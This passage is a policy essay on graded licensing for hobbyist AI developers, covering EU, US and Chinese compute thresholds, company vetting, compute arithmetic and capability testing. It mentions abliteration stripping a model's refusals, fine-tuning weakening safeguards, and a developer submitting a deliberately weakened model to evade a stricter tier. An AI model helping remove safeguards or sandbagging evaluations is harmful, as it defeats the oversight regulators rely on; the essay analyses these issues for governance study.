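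A person who uploads one adapter for fun is probably outside the Act. Someone who posts new models every week and earns part of their living from subscribers is harder to classify. In August 2025, the guide still called the exact boundary an open question.

### The thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵

The Act puts duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which it loosely defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

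By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Vergnes's $998 model used far less, since the rented processors could have performed at most about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations at full 16-bit speed. Reaching 10²³ at the same prices would cost at least $36,000, which most individuals couldn't afford but a well-funded volunteer group could.

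The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it because several of the smaller models on its list of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. The higher threshold also lets hobbyists use more compute before they reach it.

The threshold alone doesn't determine whether the rules cover a model. They don't cover a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP if transcription is all it does well, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

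The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can argue that the model's abilities don't match those of the most advanced models, but not that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this class if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

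Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to update this threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the Commission could change it without reopening the whole law. In early 2026 the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

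### The one-third rule for modified models

The rule on modification matters more for most hobbyists. In principle, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model.

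If the person doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold:

- For a base model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Commission raises the 10²⁵ threshold, this value will rise with it.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Fine-tuning a 28-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20,000 times less than the lower of these values. The hobbyist would need about 200 billion tokens to cross it, and the computing would cost at least $12,000 at Vergnes's prices.

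The Commission made the rule relative because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed compute threshold, someone adapting a large model would become a provider after a much smaller change than someone adapting a small one. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test in 2025 and described the test as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties.

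The one-third compute threshold almost certainly leaves out quantizing, merging and ordinary adapters. It probably also leaves out abliteration, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. The FAQ describes passing the threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider. However, the underlying test is whether the modified model has a significantly different systemic risk, and a strict reader could argue that an abliterated version of a powerful model does.

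Someone who passes the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the base model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents.

### What the open-source exemptions leave in place

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but they are exempt from the other three duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

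To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A hobbyist who limits the model to non-commercial use, even out of caution or public spirit, therefore loses the exemption. A hobbyist also loses it by charging for the model or making people view advertisements on the only site that offers it. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions, and a developer may verify users' identities before letting them download the model.

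The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a private person with no turnover theoretically faces the €15 million maximum. A fine near that amount is very unlikely, since the Commission has promised a staged and proportionate approach and has so far turned to much larger developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents.

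### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban applies regardless of training compute, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited uses.

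Releasing a system is illegal if its purpose is to make such images. It is also illegal if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with little technical work and the system lacks adequate safeguards. These rules could apply to a hobbyist who adapts an image generator to undress people in photographs, or to one who puts an "uncensored" generator online without considering how visitors will use it.

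The ban applies to systems, however, and a set of weights is not a system until someone adds an interface or other working parts. The ban might therefore not cover an adapter file, even though it covers a website that runs the same adapter. Running the website for free may not exempt it, because the Act limits placing a system on the market to commercial activity but doesn't mention commerce in its definition of putting one into service. The Act largely doesn't cover purely private use, though criminal law may still apply, especially to images of children.

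### American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's lower threshold. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

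California's total includes later fine-tuning, but it counts only the compute that the developer personally used or intends to use. If someone downloads a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and adds an adapter, the original training doesn't count toward their total. At Vergnes's prices, reaching the threshold independently would cost at least $36 million.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's law. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million and begin on 1 January 2027.

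Earlier American rules went further in some ways. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, because a specialised model might gain dangerous abilities with much less compute than a general one. Companies didn't need approval in either case. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

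California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one would have become responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept its duties for the modified version.

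The fine-tuning clause was therefore very favorable to hobbyists. But it gave the original developer a reason not to publish weights, since the developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with them.

### The federal review of 2026

In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order asking leading AI companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and said it did not impose a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

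On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, listed in an appendix to a letter from the Commerce Secretary. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public until 1 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime", and an October analysis in Lawfare also described it as licensing in practice.

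This description is reasonable, because export controls already make it illegal to supply certain goods or technology abroad without permission, and a company that has watched a rival lose its best models has little reason to treat a government request as optional. But the arrangement has no published standard. In Mowshowitz's summary, the policy writer Dean Ball complained that the White House didn't know what its rules would be and would refuse by default until it had some. ATF similarly failed to say how fast a rocket propellant had to burn before it counted as an explosive. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

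The review applies to the most capable models, and so to a handful of companies. Mowshowitz understood that an American developer whose models were only as good as China's could do "pretty much whatever you want", which would easily include anything a hobbyist trains. The review affected hobbyists as customers, because they couldn't use Fable 5 for more than two weeks. They still had the open-weight models on their own computers.

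### China's filing duties

China regulates people who offer generative AI to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, define a provider as an organisation or individual that offers such a service, including through a programming interface. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the authorities expect providers to finish this process before launch, so it works more like a licence than a registration.

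On paper, a private person who puts a chatbot online for the Chinese public can have the same duties as a company, but someone who fine-tunes a model at home and offers no public service has none of them. It is unclear under the Measures whether publishing weights without a working service makes someone a provider.

### How companies vet individual users

AI companies already run something close to a graded scheme for the use of their models, though not for training. A request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or a thief, so companies restrict some cybersecurity and biology tasks for ordinary users and relax the restrictions for people they have vetted. These permissions are private arrangements, and breaking their conditions isn't in itself a crime.

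In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals who verified their identity do defensive security work with fewer interruptions from the model's safeguards. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. In April the company added more tiers and reserved for the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. The same month, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program for professionals who look for vulnerabilities or test clients' defences by attacking them.

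The entry checks mostly cover who applicants are and why they want access. Applicants don't have to pass an exam, as amateur radio operators do, or demonstrate a safe project, as rocket fliers do. These checks may be a better choice than a skills test for deliberate misuse, which a skills test does little to stop. But someone with a stolen identity can get around them, and a talented amateur with no employer or published work may find it hard to prove a good purpose.

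Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and can lose access if they break them. The company prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI can act on violations much faster than the FCC could with CB users, because the model runs on OpenAI's own computers, where it can monitor requests and close accounts. It can't do this when someone runs an open-weight model at home.

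Individuals have had a harder time getting access for biology. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described a less restricted version for selected business customers in fields such as biodefence. The company judged these customers on their intended use and on their biosafety and security controls, which a person working alone would struggle to show. The government's list for Mythos 5 was stricter, because it named institutions and gave individuals no way to apply.

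### Each rule and its effect on a lone developer

| Rule | Trigger | Effect on a lone developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Normally more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video; commercial release | Unlikely to apply; if it does, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, plus documentation if the model isn't open-source |
| EU: systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission's decision | None in practice |
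| EU: modified models | More than a third of the original training compute; if unknown, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a base model with systemic risk | None for ordinary fine-tuning |
| EU: sexual deepfake ban | Purpose of the system, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Can apply at any model size, especially to someone who runs a public image generator |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None in practice |
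| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | None in practice |
| US: 2023 executive order, rescinded | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological-sequence models | None now; it required reports from companies |
| California: SB 1047, vetoed | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | Never took effect |
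| US: 2026 pre-release review | No published threshold; applied to the most capable models | No duties, but possible loss of access to company models |
| China: security assessment and filing | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Can apply to an individual who runs such a service, but not to private training |
| Company vetting | A request for wider cybersecurity or biology abilities | Identity or purpose checks, and loss of access for misuse; no effect on models run at home |

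## Can training compute mark the tiers?

European and American lawmakers mostly define their thresholds for AI models in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. A graded licence for hobbyists could use the same measure with lower thresholds. Compute separates the largest companies from everyone else fairly well, but it is a poor way to rank hobbyists because most of what a hobbyist's model can do comes from a base model that someone else trained.

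### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will need before starting it, so a regulator can apply a rule before a dangerous model exists. Testing a model's abilities is possible only after it has been trained. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that compute can be measured objectively, is needed to train any model, and can be checked by an inspector afterwards.

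Training an advanced model costs millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold also exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers. The article lists this as another advantage, but it is a drawback for a licence meant to cover hobbyists.

Compute also tracks ability, at least among models trained from scratch at around the same time. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, which smoothly reduce the model's errors in predicting text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

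Practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP could hardly add or multiply, and scores jumped at about that level. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Either way, a regulator can't calculate the compute at which a particular dangerous ability will appear the way a rocket flier can calculate a rocket's momentum before lighting the motor.

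There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out failed experiments and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

### The arithmetic of a home training run

As an equation, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token is

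*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them *N* is the part in use.

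The smallest version of GPT-2, a popular model for beginners to reproduce, has 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes about

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Fully fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or very roughly 75 million English words, takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An adapter would need about a third less, because the computer can skip working out adjustments for the parameters it leaves unchanged.

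The table shows how long each job would take on a home graphics card, assuming the card can sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second and has enough memory. The full fine-tune wouldn't fit on most gaming cards, so a hobbyist would rent a larger one or train an adapter.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on one home card |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 13 hours |
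| Small GPT-2 from scratch | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 21 hours |
| Vergnes's $998 model | At most 2.8 × 10²¹ | Up to 11 months |
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 32 years |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,200 years |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years |

The first two runs each used less than 1/13,000 of the compute set by the lowest of these legal thresholds. To cover both, a regulator would have to set the threshold below 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A student with a home graphics card would cross a threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP in under three hours, so a university course in which everyone trains a small language model could need a licence for each student.

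Independent researchers would need a license too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained a series of small models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each to find out how much AI progress comes from better data. The models could handle simple multiple-choice tests but little else.

Ranking by compute also puts the two worked examples in the wrong order. Training the small GPT-2 takes more compute than the fine-tune, but the GPT-2 struggles to write a coherent page, while a good 8-billion-parameter model can write software. A scheme based on the hobbyist's own compute would require the higher licence for the weaker model.

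### The base model as a bought motor

Total impulse works as a measure for rockets because it limits what one flight can do. A motor can't give a rocket more momentum than its total impulse, however carefully someone builds the rocket.

Fine-tuning compute sets no such limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing among four answers. A DeepSeek model from May 2025, nearly the same size and based on Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 61 percent. Fine-tuning either model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a hobbyist who did the same work on both would end up with two very different models.

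The base model is like a bought rocket motor, in that a company with far more expertise made it and it supplies nearly all the power. Rocket clubs count the whole impulse of a bought motor towards the flier's level, even though the flier had no part in making it. A licence that counted only the hobbyist's fine-tuning compute would leave out the source of nearly all the model's capability.

A regulator could also count the compute used to train the base model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the hobbyist's fine-tune adds only 1/150,000 of that. Anyone who adapts that model would be over 10²³ FLOP before starting, even someone who trains it on ten poems. A developer's tier would then depend almost entirely on their choice of base model.

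Limiting which base models each tier can use would be closer to the rocket clubs' rules, under which a Level 1 flier can buy an H motor but not an L. But a flier uses up a motor on each flight, while a developer can run a base model repeatedly and copy it at almost no cost. A motor also loses its certification if a flier deliberately modifies it, and fine-tuning always modifies the model.

Another problem in practice is that developers often don't publish how much training compute they used, so even specialists have to estimate it. A rocket motor, by contrast, has its letter class and average thrust in its name.

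### Better algorithms and better data

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, as developers find better training methods and prepare better data. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests.

Estimates of how fast the required compute falls vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The estimates it collects for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They vary partly because few models have both a known training compute and scores on a test that stays useful for long, and partly because many estimates assume that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one time, which is clearly false.

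Researchers are also measuring different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate, with gains of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size are held fixed. A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on how governments could restrain AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at whichever model reached each level of ability with the least compute, and combines the trends using subjective weights.

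A hobbyist's home card running for a year can do about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/32 of 10²³. The next table shows how long better methods alone would take, at these rates, to let one card train in a year a model that needs 10²³ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 7 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2 to 5 years |
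| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 18 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 10 months |

The faster rows probably don't apply to people training from scratch at home. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period one by one and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, even with innovations from other studies included.

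Much of the remaining efficiency gain seems to depend on training scale. A modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³, the gain would exceed 20,000 times. Epoch AI points out that this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short.

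*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is a more direct guide to home training because it used small models. It combined public training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han suspect that filtering the data matters more for small models than for large ones.

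At that rate, the gap in the table would take more than five years to close. But a hobbyist who downloads a base model doesn't have to wait, because the company that trained the model has already given it the gains that come with size.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides the newest evidence on the pace. It reports how well the company's base models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and is lower for better predictions. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next.

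Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose 2 percent a year before February 2026 and has risen 17 percent a year since.

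Compute thresholds would become outdated much faster if the sudden bend in the line came from better methods. If OpenAI just started using more compute, the thresholds would work as intended, because the larger runs would cross them. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with larger training runs. This plausibly explains the bend, and it would mean that the recent pace may not last.

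The measurement also has weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through.

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on this measure. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity would be "directionally much better than just compute", because efficiency gains account for so much of recent progress. Perplexity wouldn't help much with hobbyists, though. Scores from different model families are hard to compare, and a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals probably leaves its ability to predict ordinary text almost unchanged.

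### Ability from outside pretraining

Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the developer rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o scored 49 percent on GPQA Diamond and o3 scored 83 percent.

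Reinforcement learning is more of a problem for perplexity than for compute, because a rule that counts all training compute would include it. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is harder for such a rule to handle. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 scored 62 percent.

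The EU's method would count the compute used to generate the answers. A hobbyist who collects them from a company's chatbot can't know that figure, because the company doesn't publish how much compute each answer takes.

People can also improve a model's abilities without training it further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a modest model becomes much more capable when a program lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and correct its own mistakes. Someone can write such a program on a laptop without adding to the model's training compute.

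More computation at the time of use helps too. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Sampling many answers from a model is useful only if the person can recognise a correct one, as a programmer can by running the code. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model take about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one six-hundredth of the compute in the fine-tuning example.

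Ansari suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and how much training compute the methods can replace surely depends on the task. Making 50 attempts may help a lot with a maths problem, but attempts at a laboratory procedure are slow and expensive to check.

### How soon frontier ability runs at home

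Epoch AI estimates that a single top gaming card, which cost less than $2,500 at the time, can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, when it was released in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December.

The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI's data also end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since then.

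More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, at 93 days on 3 December 2026. These models don't fit on a home computer. The largest have about a terabyte of weights, some 30 times the memory of a gaming graphics card, so a hobbyist has to rent hardware or wait for a smaller model that performs as well.

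All these figures are for running a model, and training one from scratch takes far more hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run. Fine-tuning an adapter is much closer to running a model than to training one from scratch, and someone who can run a model can often fine-tune an adapter for it with a bit more memory.

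A tier based on fine-tuning compute would therefore let people adapt more capable models every year, even if the rule never changed. Suppose the entry tier had allowed 10¹⁹ FLOP since 2023. That year, a beginner could have adapted a model that barely beat guessing on hard science questions, and by 2025 they could have adapted one that got most of them right. The rocket clubs don't have this problem, because an H motor made today has the same maximum impulse as one made 20 years ago.

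### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating it. Other defenders whom Ansari cites would add tests of ability and monitoring after release. Ansari also thinks compute is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but isn't enough on its own. The AI researcher Sara Hooker is more critical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

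The defence of compute thresholds is convincing when applied to large companies. A regulator with a small staff can ignore thousands of developers and examine the few that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It will miss some models, but it can use other rules to catch those. The companies it examines can afford the cost of the paperwork.

A compute threshold is much less useful for sorting hobbyists. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover almost none of them, while one of 10¹⁸ would cover students. An intermediate threshold, such as 10²¹, would miss most hobbyists who fine-tune existing models, because reaching it with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 21 billion tokens, far more than most of them use. It would instead cover enthusiasts like Vergnes, who train their own models from scratch and get something weaker than what they could have downloaded for free.

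Updating the threshold doesn't fix this, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. To control a fixed level of ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as training gets more efficient. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ would reach 10¹⁸ in seven years. If the compute required only halves each year, that would take about 23 years. Barnett warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

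A regulator might instead leave the threshold alone or raise it, on the grounds that today's dangerous abilities will be less dangerous once people have had time to prepare. For example, if software companies use the best models to find and fix their own security flaws first, a hobbyist who gets the same ability a year later can do less damage with it. This argument depends on defenders using the time, and it is weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update.

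Training compute makes most sense as a way to mark tiers for the few volunteer groups that could afford to train a strong base model from scratch. They have to plan and pay for the run in advance, so they could report it before it starts. They also aren't starting from someone else's model, so their compute is a reasonable, if rough, guide to what the finished model can do.

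## Could tiers follow a model's abilities or its release instead?

A licensing authority could also set tiers by what a finished model can do, what subject it deals with, or how widely its developer shares it. All three are more directly related than training compute to the harm a hobbyist's model might cause. But abilities are expensive to test properly, subjects are hard to define, and limits on sharing don't restrict people who keep their models to themselves.

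*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, recommends choosing a threshold that matches the rule's purpose. For example, if lawmakers want to discourage the misuse of a dangerous ability, tests of that ability may be appropriate. American law already takes a similar approach to children's products, which laboratories test for lead against a limit of 100 parts per million. Unlike chemists testing for lead, however, AI researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

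### How testers measure abilities

In the simplest capability evaluations, testers ask a model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. In others, they give the model tools and a task, such as finding a security flaw in a program. A human trial measures how much the model helps people by comparing those who use it with those who don't.

A question test takes little compute to run. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to answer 1,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each, which a home graphics card could in theory do in about five minutes. The main expenses are paying experts to write good questions and keeping the questions secret, so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

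Chance also affects the score. If a model would get half of all possible questions right, its score on a random sample of 200 has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

About one time in 20, the score would be off by more than 7 points. With 1,000 questions, that margin falls to about 3 points. A model close to a threshold could therefore end up in either tier by chance.

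A licensing test for models would also give hobbyists who wanted to avoid the stricter tier a reason to want a bad result, whereas radio amateurs want to do well in their exam. A hobbyist could submit a deliberately weakened copy of the model and keep the original, and the examiner might never know.

### A trial with 153 beginners

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

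The participants worked independently in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

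Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

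This is somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But newer models and specialised biology tools may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

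Realistic tests like this trial also take a lot of time and money. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and were paid for more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $450,000. No authority could run such a trial for every hobbyist's model, and even this one couldn't measure the benefit precisely enough to show reliably which side of a threshold a model is on.

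### Who would test a hobbyist's model?

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some companies' models before release, but they aren't set up to test thousands of small ones. Hugging Face gains roughly 2,500 new models a day, so testing each for an hour would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

The authority couldn't rely on what developers already publish either. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had some documentation, and 376 had safety sections. But these sections often contain only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested the model. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

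It would be much cheaper to test each popular base model once and give its derivatives the same tier. The rocket clubs do this with commercial motors, which they certify before anyone flies them. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even by accident. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. The base model's tier would therefore have to be a minimum, with further tests for derivatives that deal with sensitive subjects.

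Inherited tiers would also affect many harmless projects. Once a popular base model reached the restricted tier, someone who adapted it to write recipes would need the same licence as someone who adapted it to look for security flaws.

### Results that arrive after training

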